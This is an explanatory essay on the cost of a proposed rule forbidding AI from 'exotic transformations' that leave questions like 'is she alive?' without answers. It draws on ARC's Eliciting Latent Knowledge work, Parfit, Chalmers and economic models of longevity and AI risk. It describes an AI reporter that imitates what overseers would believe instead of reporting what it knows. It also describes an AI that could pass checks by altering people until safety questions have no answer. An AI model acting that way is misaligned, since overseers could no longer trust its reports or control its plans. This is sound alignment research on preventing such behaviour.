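# What it would cost to forbid AI from transforming the world beyond human concepts

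## What is the restriction, and why would anyone want it?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems whose plans nobody can follow. One way to keep such systems answerable to people is *the restriction*, a rule that AI may not bring about exotic transformations. An *exotic transformation* is a change after which important human questions about people or things no longer have one right answer. Today the question "is she alive?" nearly always has one right answer, whether or not anyone knows it, but after some imaginable changes it might not. Suppose a machine copies the structure of a woman's brain, runs the copy as software and destroys the original, a procedure known as mind uploading. People who agree on every physical detail can still disagree about whether she survived.

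The reasoning behind the restriction comes largely from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) were looking for a way to get honest answers from an AI that knows more than its overseers, and the case for the restriction builds on a side remark they made there.

### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so the owner trains an AI to do it. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes what the camera shows now and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge such videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

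This can work without anyone understanding the actions, because a person only has to recognise a diamond on a pedestal. But the camera would show the same picture whether a plan stopped the thief, replaced the diamond with a good fake, or put a screen in front of the camera. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is already in a bad position. The owner could also refuse to use any plan he cannot follow, but they worry that incomprehensible plans may work so well that somebody will use them anyway.

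The predictor itself is a better source of information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, its computation must have accounted for the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. In the vault, this means adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

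The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. But two different reporters would answer every easy case correctly. The *direct translator* looks up the answer in the predictor's own picture of events and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. They agree on easy cases because people are right about those. When a thief fools every possible viewer, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, and if the people who label the data make mistakes, those mistakes favour the human simulator.

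The problem is still open. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally defined an honest answer as the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the AI observes. They then proved that even flawless feedback during training does not guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well in training, the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that dishonesty is possible but not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals instead of judging its behaviour. There is some evidence that models contain knowledge such methods could find. *Evaluation-Conditioned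 Training* (2026) cites experiments in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that track the truth without labelling any examples as true or false.

### When the AI lacks the concepts people use

Reading answers off the predictor would be fairly simple if it represented the world in terms of diamonds and pedestals, but it may not. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

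Some mismatches are mild. A person might track the diamond by whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what sits at each point in space. A translator can search those points for the diamond and then check which of the person's places it is in. Christiano and colleagues imagine a worse mismatch, in which an AI forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or prefers. They worry most about messy cases, in which the AI relies on regularities that a person would not recognise as concepts at all. The most accurate model of the vault might contain no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

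Nobody knows how far real systems go in this direction. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts they seem to share probably differ. It proposes coining new words for both human and machine concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "alien concepts" as those a machine uses that people could not understand even with effort and good explanations. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, rests on the conjecture that few alien concepts are vital to what a model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) holds that human thought covers only some of the ways a system could represent the world.

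Friedl and colleagues leave this difficulty out of their proof by assuming that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers to exactly one of them. So ELK is hard even when the concepts match. When they don't, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

### Questions with one right answer

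A question can have an answer even when a mismatch of concepts makes that answer very hard to obtain. A *determinate question* has one right answer for anyone who understands what happened, given what its words now mean. "Is the diamond in the vault?" can be determinate even if nobody watching the camera could answer it, because the definition concerns someone who knows the whole story. The definition fixes the words' current meanings so that nobody can make a question determinate later by redefining "diamond" or "alive".

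Christiano and colleagues contrast two thefts in a footnote. In one, a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one. He may use tricks that no human could follow, but anyone who knew what he had done would say the diamond is not in the vault. In the other, someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one with new ones over many years. They call the first a central example of undetectable robbery and the second a non-central one.

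The second owner could know the history of every atom and still be unsure how to answer "Is my diamond still there?" No diamond ever left the room, and the stone has stayed on the pedestal throughout, as hard and bright as before, but none of its original carbon remains. People's ordinary use of "the same diamond" never had to deal with such a case, and nothing in that use clearly settles it. A better camera or an honest AI wouldn't help, because the owner isn't missing any facts. The footnote only calls the case non-central, and it is a further step, though a natural one, to conclude that the question has no single right answer. Other questions about the stone still have definite answers. For example, the answer to "Has anyone replaced its atoms?" is yes.

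*Narrow elicitation* is ELK limited to determinate questions that people already understand. An AI that meets this standard does not have to explain new concepts, rule on border cases, or judge whether an outcome is good. Christiano and colleagues set this limit because every training method they examined could fail on questions as plain as whether the diamond was in the room, and they saw little point in arguing about hard questions before solving the plain ones.

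They also think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People do not know what they want from the distant future, and under this plan the AI does not need to know either. It has to keep them safe and give them room to become wiser, so that they can delegate the hard questions, step by step, to their future selves. Keeping people safe then resembles keeping the diamond safe. The overseers need to answer questions of plain fact, such as whether the healthy-looking people on camera are really there, or whether they are automata, actors, or people with tiny computers driving some of their neurons. If the world is going well, they argue, such questions will not be borderline. By the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, "something has already gone wrong", so it does not matter whether the AI can answer correctly in ambiguous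 cases.

### From a remark to a rule

The restriction is that last remark turned into a rule. Christiano and colleagues do not make this inference, but it is hard to avoid once overseers start to use narrow answers to choose between plans. Suppose one plan leads to a world in which "are these people alive?" has no right answer. The overseers still have to score the plan. Letting it through would give an AI a way around every other safeguard. An AI that would fail the test by killing people, or by faking the evidence that they live, could pass by altering them until the question had no right answer. If the overseers count a missing answer as a failure, the AI will avoid all such worlds, which amounts to a ban on exotic transformations. They might also shelve the plan until people have learned enough to judge it, which is a temporary ban.

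The weak point is the remark itself. It is convincing about changes that an AI imposes on people who did not ask for them. It is much less clear that something has gone wrong when a dying woman asks to be uploaded, knowing that philosophers will dispute whether she survived. Christiano and colleagues had in mind a period when people are still finding out what they want, and ambiguity about who is alive is a reasonable warning sign then. A ban would forbid the ambiguity even where the people concerned had understood and chosen it.

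They do not propose banning exotic transformations. They accept that important events will happen which people cannot understand or even ask about, and they would be content for an AI to attribute such events to chance, or to report that something beyond its understanding had happened. But they will not accept ignorance about the most mundane consequences. In their example, AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people cannot tell whether it makes drones that will try to kill everyone. People need not understand the engineering, but they must be able to find out whether the factory makes such drones. The restriction would likewise allow an AI to work with physics that no human grasps, as long as the questions people care about still had answers.

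### What the rule might cost

A safe AI does little good if it is so expensive or so weak that people choose a different one. The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI compared with the best unsafe alternative. The entry *alignment tax* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as additional cost alone. markovial and Dakara also count lost performance, and describe two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe AI and none. They expect reality to fall somewhere between. A safe AI is *competitive* if its tax is small enough that its users are not outpaced.

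Christiano and colleagues require a solution to the ELK problem to be competitive with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that someone would train with no thought for safety. A solution adds the ability to answer questions honestly. The resulting model must take a similar amount of computation to train and a similar time to run. When nobody is asking it questions, it must also do about as well at the original task, as measured by its loss, the error score that training reduces. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that if the benchmark took a hundred times as much computation, making it honest would add less than a hundred times as much as before. This standard rules out the natural remedy of having people study the world, with AI help, until they understand everything the AI does, because that could take far more computation than training the AI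 took.

The standard covers the cost of getting honest answers but leaves out what is lost by acting on them. A reporter might add one per cent to the cost of training, and the overseers might then use it to reject the AI's most effective plans because they rely on exotic transformations. The restriction therefore adds a second tax to the one ARC tries to keep low, and its size depends on what the rejected plans would have achieved.

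That loss could take three forms. Most directly, the ban might cover radical medicine, manufacturing that assembles goods molecule by molecule, mind uploading and some kinds of space settlement, and people who would have lived longer or better because of them would go without. The second is slower decisions. *Deferral* means leaving a decision to people, or to their wiser future selves, before the AI acts on it, so work that a machine could finish in a day might wait years for a human verdict. The third is a weaker position against AI whose owners ignore the rule. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it gathers *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power that can later serve whatever goals their owner settles on. This is part of what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain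 long-run influence has an equally effective counterpart for people with aligned AI. But if the fastest ways to gain influence require exotic transformations, people who keep to the restriction cannot copy them.

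## Which transformations would it rule out?

The size of these losses depends on which projects the restriction would stop, and a list of technologies is a poor guide to that. Medicine, molecular manufacturing, mind uploading and space settlement each include some projects that leave every important question with an answer and some that don't. A ban on "nanotechnology" would stop a machine for making furniture but miss a drug that rebuilt its user's brain.

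### Method, product and person

A project can be exotic in its method, its product, or its effect on a person. A method is exotic if people cannot follow how it works. A product is exotic if people's present words do not settle what it is. An effect on a person is exotic if it leaves questions such as "is she alive?" without an answer. The restriction concerns the state of the world after the change, so an exotic method alone does not break it. An exotic product breaks it only if people care about the question that cannot be answered. An exotic effect on a person will nearly always break it.

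The method can still matter indirectly, because some words imply something about a thing's history. People expect a strawberry to have grown on a plant, and they expect "the same chair" not to have been swapped for another. Christiano and colleagues discuss three borderline cases of this kind to explain which questions an honest AI must answer, so using them to find the limits of the restriction is an inference.

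In one example, people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so "is that really a strawberry?" may have no right answer. But people can still tell the object from an ordinary strawberry by asking where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before any AI did anything strange. For the object on the plate, people might be able to say only that something beyond human understanding produced it. Someone who wants to be sure of getting a strawberry can therefore insist on one with a normal past. If they only want to eat the object, they need to know whether it is poisonous, and that question also has an answer.

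In the chair case, a woman sits on a chair at 7:05 and asks a minute later whether it is the same one. If nobody has touched it, the AI should say yes, even if its own model of the world contains only shifting physical fields and no chairs. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the AI would be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. If someone has instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time within that minute, it is less clear whether it is the same chair, but it is still false that nothing happened to it. Christiano and colleagues care little about whether it is the same chair and a great deal about whether something happened to it, because an overseer needs to know *why* things still look normal.

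In the last case, there are tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because a machine nudged one of his neurons. Alice never had an explanation for his choice beyond chance, so the AI may call it chance. Then she asks him for the capital of France. She does have an explanation for why he says "Paris": he learned it in school and is answering honestly. If machines have replaced that part of his brain and are computing the answer themselves, her explanation is false. Questions about Bob's mind therefore keep definite answers as far as people's ordinary understanding of minds extends, which is well short of the chemistry of single neurons.

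This leaves a gap in the restriction's protection. Machines could change what Bob ends up wanting by nudging him in small, random-looking ways, without changing the answers to "is he alive?" and "is he Bob?" Christiano and colleagues treat this kind of manipulation as a problem that needs its own solution.

### Medicines and replacement brain cells

The restriction would allow a cancer drug that an AI found using a model nobody can interpret. The drug is still a molecule, and doctors can test whether patients who take it recover, as they would with any other drug. Christiano and colleagues think such models could become the best route to biological knowledge. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and they think the second might cost much more to train.

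Patients do not need a correct theory of their illness either. In another of their examples, the overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use that word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should say that miasma was not to blame. Because the word's meaning is fuzzy at the edges, they would not use this example to judge a training method. It still suggests that medicine could advance far beyond people's understanding of biology without making their questions about illness meaningless.

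A treatment that replaces brain cells raises a harder problem. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a machine that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and a copy takes over his life. *The Unimportance of Identity*, an essay in which Parfit draws on the book, considers a range of cases in which surgeons replace some proportion of a patient's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, the patient wakes up. Suppose that if they replace all of them, someone else does. If in every case in between the person who wakes up either is or isn't the patient, then at some point a few extra cells must make the difference. That is hard to believe, and no experiment could find the point,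 because whether the surgeons replaced 30, 50 or 70 per cent, the person who woke up would remember the patient's life and feel sure of being him.

Some readers will say that the traveller survives even complete replacement. Parfit answers them with a second series of cases, in which the new cells also differ more and more from the old ones, until the surgeons have built a replica of Greta Garbo. The patient has clearly not survived as Garbo's replica, so there must again be cases in the middle that nobody can classify.

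Parfit concludes that in some of these cases it is neither true nor false that the patient survives. He calls the question "empty", because someone could know everything that happened and still have no answer, only a choice of descriptions. In *A Response* (1987), he compares this with a club that stops meeting and is revived years later by other people, with the same name and rules and perhaps some of the old members. Anyone who knows that history knows all there is to know, whether or not they call it the same club. An empty question is almost exactly a question that is not determinate, and Parfit's is the best argument that some changes to people really would be exotic. It assumes that people have no soul, or anything similar that must be either wholly present or wholly absent. Parfit thinks souls might have existed but that the evidence is against them. Someone who believes in souls can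 say that every case has an answer, even if nobody could ever discover it.

The argument does not rule out all replacement of neurons, because the rule would depend on how much is replaced and how fast. Parfit says that with 1 per cent of the cells replaced, the resulting person would clearly be the patient, so the repair of a small injury should be allowed. His series also concerns single operations, and slow replacement may be less troubling. Parfit holds that a wooden ship repaired bit by bit over fifty years is still the same ship, even when none of the original wood is left. He adds that this is true of only some kinds of things, so it doesn't settle the case of the slowly replaced diamond. But most cells in a human body, apart from some brain cells, are replaced several times in a lifetime, and no one thinks a new person has appeared. Swapping a few neurons a week for new living ones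 might therefore leave "is she the same person?" with a clear answer, when swapping half the brain in one afternoon would not.

People also use "the same person" more loosely. When they say that someone is "no longer the same person" after an accident, they usually mean that her character has changed. A drug could make a timid woman bold without creating any doubt about who she is. The restriction concerns whether the original person still exists, and only an extreme change of character would raise that question. On some views, such a change ends one person's existence and begins another's.

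### Molecular manufacturing

A molecular factory that makes ordinary kitchen chairs is a simple case. People may understand nothing about how it places the atoms, but they call something a chair because of its shape and use, so the product is a chair. If a customer orders a copy of her grandmother's chair, everyone knows which one is the original. As with the factory in Tanzania, the overseers would still need to know whether it also makes weapons.

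Similar machines might rebuild living tissue, for example by growing new skin over a burn or replacing a failing liver. On one common view, which Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist as long as enough of her brain does, provided the brain has not been divided between two people. The rival view is that she continues to exist if her memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. A new liver would not make her a different person on either view. These machines could become exotic when they work on the brain, where the amount and speed of replacement matter in the same way as they do for a surgeon. Whether the overseers classify the treatment as medicine or manufacturing makes no difference to the patient's identity.

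### Is an uploaded person alive, and is she the same person?

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes three ways to move a mind into a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer and build a working computer model of it. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn how each neuron behaves and then replace it, until no original neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it intact. Anyone considering uploading has to ask whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person.

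Philosophers disagree about the first question. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think that the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. But he also argues that a complete physical description of a system would not reveal whether it has experiences, and no instrument can measure them. So the question may have a definite answer that nobody can confirm. The overseers would still be unable to score the plan, and would probably treat it with the same caution.

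He gives two arguments about whether the upload is the same person, and they reach opposite conclusions. Suppose technicians copy Dave's brain without harming it, so that there is now a BioDave, who has the old body, and a DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make him Dave, so on this argument destructive uploading kills the original person.

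Now suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits every month for 100 months. It seems hard to believe that any single step could kill him, so he should still be Dave at the end. If he survives a replacement that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. A replacement that takes seconds is very close to replacing the whole brain at once, so this argument implies that he survives destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks both arguments have some force but cannot both be right. He leans towards survival, but says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure.

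One could resist the second argument by saying that survival comes in degrees, or that in some of the middle months there is no fact about whether the person is Dave. This is close to Parfit's view. Chalmers finds it counterintuitive, and thinks people survive gradual uploading at least as well as they survive the ordinary passage of years. He accepts that "is it the same ship?" may be a question about words, but thinks the question of whether a person survives is about more than words.

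In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives Parfit's machine, and 31 per cent that he dies. This disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. If minds are concrete things instead, destructive uploading is death, and an ordinary rule against killing would cover it. If Chalmers's optimism is right, the upload is the same person, and there is no reason to forbid the procedure on grounds of identity. The restriction adds something to existing rules only if there is no answer to whether the person survives. But overseers who could not tell which of these was true would have to treat uploading as exotic anyway.

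If "is this her?" has no answer, then "is she alive?" has none either, because on the ordinary view, as Parfit puts it, a person is still alive if someone living is that person. Chalmers thinks that complete physical knowledge would be enough to tell whether a system is alive, but that would settle only whether the computer is alive, and her family wants to know about her.

Some work on uploading would still be harmless, because doubt about who someone is begins when somebody runs a whole mind. If a scan leaves the brain intact and nobody ever runs it as a program, the result is one living person and a large file. Simulating a small piece of brain tissue to study epilepsy doesn't raise that doubt either.

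### Habitats, probes and digital settlers

An AI might build space habitats with methods and materials that no engineer understands. The restriction would allow them if ordinary biological people lived there, because there would still be facts about how many people there are, who they are and whether they are well. The habitats might still be dangerous. Christiano and colleagues imagine air slightly different from the air people evolved to breathe, which slowly damages their judgement without obvious symptoms. Questions about the settlers' identity would still have answers, even as the settlers became unfit to make decisions. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping people, where possible, in conditions like those they are adapted to. This separate rule would constrain habitats more than the restriction would.

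Self-copying probes need not transform the world beyond human concepts. If a probe lands on an asteroid, builds another probe and moves on, there can still be plain answers about how many probes there are, where they are and whether they carry weapons. But if later generations redesign themselves until nobody can classify what they have built as machinery or as life, the question "does anyone live there?" might have no answer, and people could well care about that.

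It may be unclear whether digital settlers are people, even if none of them was ever a biological person. If they can copy and merge themselves, it may also be unclear how many of them there are. Christiano and colleagues accept that judging the moral value of an alien form of life might require concepts that people don't yet have.

### Where the rule applies, and for how long

The *global version* of the restriction applies everywhere, including remote factories and other star systems. The *local version* applies only to people and their surroundings. The table gives a verdict on each case under both versions. These verdicts are inferences from the arguments above, and several could change with the details.

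| Project | What is exotic about it | Global version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug found by an opaque model | Method | Allows | Allows |
| Replacing a small share of neurons, or replacing them slowly with living cells | Method | Probably allows | Probably allows |
| Replacing much of a brain in one operation | Effect on a person | Blocks | Blocks |
| Molecular factory that makes ordinary chairs | Method | Allows | Allows |
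| Machines that rebuild skin or a liver | Method | Allows | Allows |
| Uploading a living person | Product and effect on a person | Blocks if in doubt | Blocks if in doubt |
| Space habitats for biological people | Method | Allows | Allows |
| Self-copying probes with a fixed design | Method | Allows | Allows |
| Remote structures that are neither clearly machines nor clearly alive | Product | Blocks | Allows |
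| New digital settlers far from Earth | Product | Blocks | Allows, unless they count as people |

The two versions differ only in the last two rows, but those rows could cover almost everything an AI might build beyond the places where people live. The local version's boundary is also unclear, because it protects people, and the question of whether digital settlers are people may have no answer. Distance doesn't guarantee safety either, since a remote factory can send its products back. The overseers would have to keep asking whether anything out there threatened them.

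The local version is closer to what Christiano and colleagues have in mind. In their plan for delegating hard questions to future selves, each person judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours or so, and uses that to choose whom to trust next, usually a slightly older version of herself. Everyone in the chain must be able to tell whether the next person is safe and sane, but they don't need an answer to every question about what the AI is building on an asteroid.

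The *temporary version*, which can apply globally or locally, holds only until people have learned enough to judge a change. Some of what they lack is ordinary knowledge, such as whether an implant works as well as the neurons it replaces. But if Parfit is right about empty questions, no discovery will reveal whether the patient in the middle of his series survived, because everyone already has all the facts. A temporary ban that waited for that answer would never end, though it could end if people decided they didn't need the answer. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is the continuation of memory, character and the like. He also admits that his old belief comes back whenever he forgets the arguments. People who came to share his view after long reflection could reasonably allow uploading with the question still open.

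Familiarity with uploaded people would be a worse reason to lift the ban. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who behave normally after gradual uploading, most will be convinced that it is a form of survival. They may be right, but a mere replica would behave just as normally and be just as sure it had survived, so their experience would be weak evidence of survival.

How much would be lost depends more on the rule's scope and duration than on which technologies it covers. Every technology in the table has uses that both versions allow, so adding it to a list of suspect technologies, or removing it, affects only some of its projects. Moving from the local to the global version brings every remote project under the rule at once. Making the rule temporary turns a permanent loss into a delay, at least for people who are still alive when it ends.

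### Ordinary projects stopped by mistake

Someone has to decide which projects to allow before they go ahead. Narrow elicitation is not designed for this, because whether a question has one right answer is often itself a borderline case. Overseers would probably rely on warning signs, such as a method nobody can follow or any contact with the brain, but the cancer drug shows how these signs can mislead.

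Even a fairly accurate filter could stop far more than it should. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 useful projects are exotic. A cautious filter catches all 100 but also stops 10 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary ones. That is 990 projects stopped needlessly, about ten times as many as the filter was meant to stop. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever exotic projects are rare, because there are so many ordinary ones that the filter can stop by mistake.

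In the same example, the number of projects stopped depends on the rule's scope. If uploading made up a quarter of the exotic projects, exempting it would free 25 projects. Suppose instead that the overseers adopt the local version and that only a fifth of all projects affect people or their surroundings. The filter then examines 2,000 projects. If the other rates stay the same, it stops 20 exotic projects and 198 ordinary ones, reducing the total stopped from 1,090 to 218.

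A better filter would also help. In the original example, it would have to wrongly stop only about 1 per cent of ordinary projects, down from 10 per cent, to stop no more ordinary projects than exotic ones. Overseers could lower the rate that far by demanding stronger evidence before they stop a project, but then they would probably let some exotic projects through.

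## What would people alive today lose?

Counting blocked projects is a poor way to measure loss, because one medicine can matter more than a thousand designs for a chair. People alive today stand to lose mostly longer life, better health and higher income, all of which come in familiar units. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

loss = yearly benefit × share that needs an exotic step × years of delay

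StatisticsTimes (2025), using United Nations projections, puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 63.14 million. If the same number of people die each year, 10 per cent of them die of something only exotic medicine could prevent, and the restriction delays this medicine by five years, then the loss is 63.14 million × 0.1 × 5, or about 31.6 million deaths.

Nobody knows the other two numbers, and the result is proportional to each of them. The table shows how many deaths the formula gives for different guesses.

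| Share of deaths that only exotic medicine could prevent | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 3.2 million | 12.6 million |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 31.6 million | 126 million |
| 50% | 31.6 million | 158 million | 631 million |

The twenty-year figures are probably too low, given the shares they assume, because the United Nations expects yearly deaths to keep rising and reach 122.9 million in 2100. If the ban were permanent, the total would grow indefinitely.

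The formula also overestimates the loss in some ways. It assumes that the medicine works perfectly and reaches everyone at once, which no medicine has ever done. The loss also depends on when the delay starts. If a treatment needs six years of clinical trials and the overseers finish their review during the trials, the restriction causes no additional deaths.

Medicine only postpones death, so a count of deaths also doesn't show how much life each person loses. The 31.6 million people in the example lose 316 million years of life in total if each would have lived ten more years, and 31.6 billion if each would have lived another thousand.

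### The value of slower ageing

Economists compare the value of health and survival by asking how much money people would give up for a slightly better chance of staying healthy or alive. If each of 1,000 people would pay $11,500 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use it to evaluate policies.

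In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) applied the method to ageing, using $11.5 million as the average for Americans between 25 and 65. In their model, a person's prospects at any age are a sum over her future years. Each year counts for more if she is healthier, has more to spend or has more free time, and for less if it is far off or she is unlikely to live to see it. They matched the model to American data, with a life expectancy of 78.9 years and a healthy life expectancy of 68.5. Then they changed how fast health and survival decline with age, and calculated what people would pay for the change.

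In the Struldbrugg case, named after the people in *Gulliver's Travels* who live for ever but keep getting frailer, a 40-year-old would pay about $199,000 for an extra year of life expectancy. In the Peter Pan case, her ageing would slow down, so she would gain health as well, and the extra year would be worth about $334,000. The tenth extra year is worth 25 per cent less than the first to someone whose health declines at today's pace, but only 14 per cent less to someone who ages more slowly.

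One extra year of life expectancy from slower ageing is worth a total of $37.6 trillion to Americans, of which $29.7 trillion goes to those alive in 2017 and the rest to those not yet born. Ten extra years are worth $366.8 trillion, including $291.9 trillion to those alive in 2017. Scott and colleagues convert the ten-year figure into $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of US national income in 2019. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues extended the method to other countries and put the benefit of one extra year at 4 to 5 per cent of national income annually.

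The delay formula also applies to these figures. If a tenth of the ten-year gain needs an exotic step and the restriction delays that part by five years, Americans lose $7.2 trillion × 0.1 × 5, or $3.6 trillion. About a fifth of that loss falls on people not yet born.

These estimates measure what people would be willing to give up, not money that anyone would receive. They leave out the cost of developing and supplying the treatments, as well as differences in health and income between Americans. They also assume that ageing slows for everyone at once.

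Other assumptions give smaller but still very large numbers. Goldman and colleagues earlier valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues adjusted their own model to make the two comparable, they got $21 trillion, and they attributed the remaining gap to Goldman's assumption that ageing slows gradually. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a review, reports a 270-fold difference between the two sets of estimates, but it seems to have treated $38 trillion as a yearly sum rather than a total. A threefold difference is more realistic.

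The main limitation of these estimates for judging the restriction is that they value slower ageing regardless of its cause. An ordinary pill and a rebuilt brain would count equally if they added the same years, so the estimates don't show how much of the benefit depends on exotic methods.

### Why economic growth would not make up for it

The restriction might leave most economic growth intact, since it allows factories and machines that nobody understands as long as their products are ordinary. One might hope that people would then be rich enough not to miss the medicine. The economist Charles Jones has a model that suggests otherwise. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. He measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula:

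u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as she gets richer. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c.

With γ = 2, the formula simplifies to ū − 1/c. Jones sets c = 1 at average American consumption, about $40,000 a year. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times that, which makes ū equal to 7. A year of life today therefore scores 7 − 1 = 6. Consuming twice as much raises the score to 6.5, and ten times as much raises it to 6.9. Even unlimited wealth could not raise it above 7, so it would add at most 1 point to a year of life, while a second year at today's standard would add 6.

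Jones then imagines an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone at the start. In one version it does nothing for health, while in the other it also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each version.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
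|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is close to 1, consumption keeps its value as people get richer, so they should take huge risks to get rich. Jones finds these implications unappealing, and economists mostly use higher values of γ. With γ = 2, even an AI that immediately delivered infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1 per cent. Longer life changes how much risk is justified because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both affect how much life people get, which doesn't matter less as people get richer.

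Jones does not discuss the restriction, but his equations give a way to estimate how much people would lose under it. Suppose γ = 2 and the restriction leaves growth at 10 per cent but permanently blocks everything that would have lowered the death rate. People would then keep only about an eighth of the total benefit of the AI. If the restriction instead allowed the medicine and blocked the extra growth, they would keep about 85 per cent. If ordinary medicine could achieve half of the fall in the death rate, a ban on the rest would leave them with half of the benefit.

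By the same calculation, if the rule blocked the whole fall in the death rate for ever but removed all risk of extinction, it would be worth having only if AI without the rule carried an extinction risk above about 25 per cent. A five-year delay would do far less harm. An extra 0.5 per cent of people would die in each year of waiting, so the delay would make up for those deaths if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 2.4 percentage points.

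These results depend on numbers that Jones chose for illustration. His total also includes people not yet born, so it doesn't measure only what the living would lose. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he accepts that many would disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should tolerate less risk than his tables allow, and so give up more for a rule that reduces it.

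The averages also don't show how the loss differs between rich and poor. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times her yearly consumption, while the average American values it at six times his own. Growth is therefore worth more to her relative to longer life, and a rule that spares growth takes away a smaller part of what AI could give her. Molecular manufacturing, which the restriction would mostly allow, would matter most to poorer people if it made food, housing and clean water much cheaper. Nobody has yet built a factory that assembles everyday goods molecule by molecule, so any figure for its benefits would be a guess.

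### How long is it worth waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much larger gain than Jones's doubling of life expectancy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people should launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people who already exist matter. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies.

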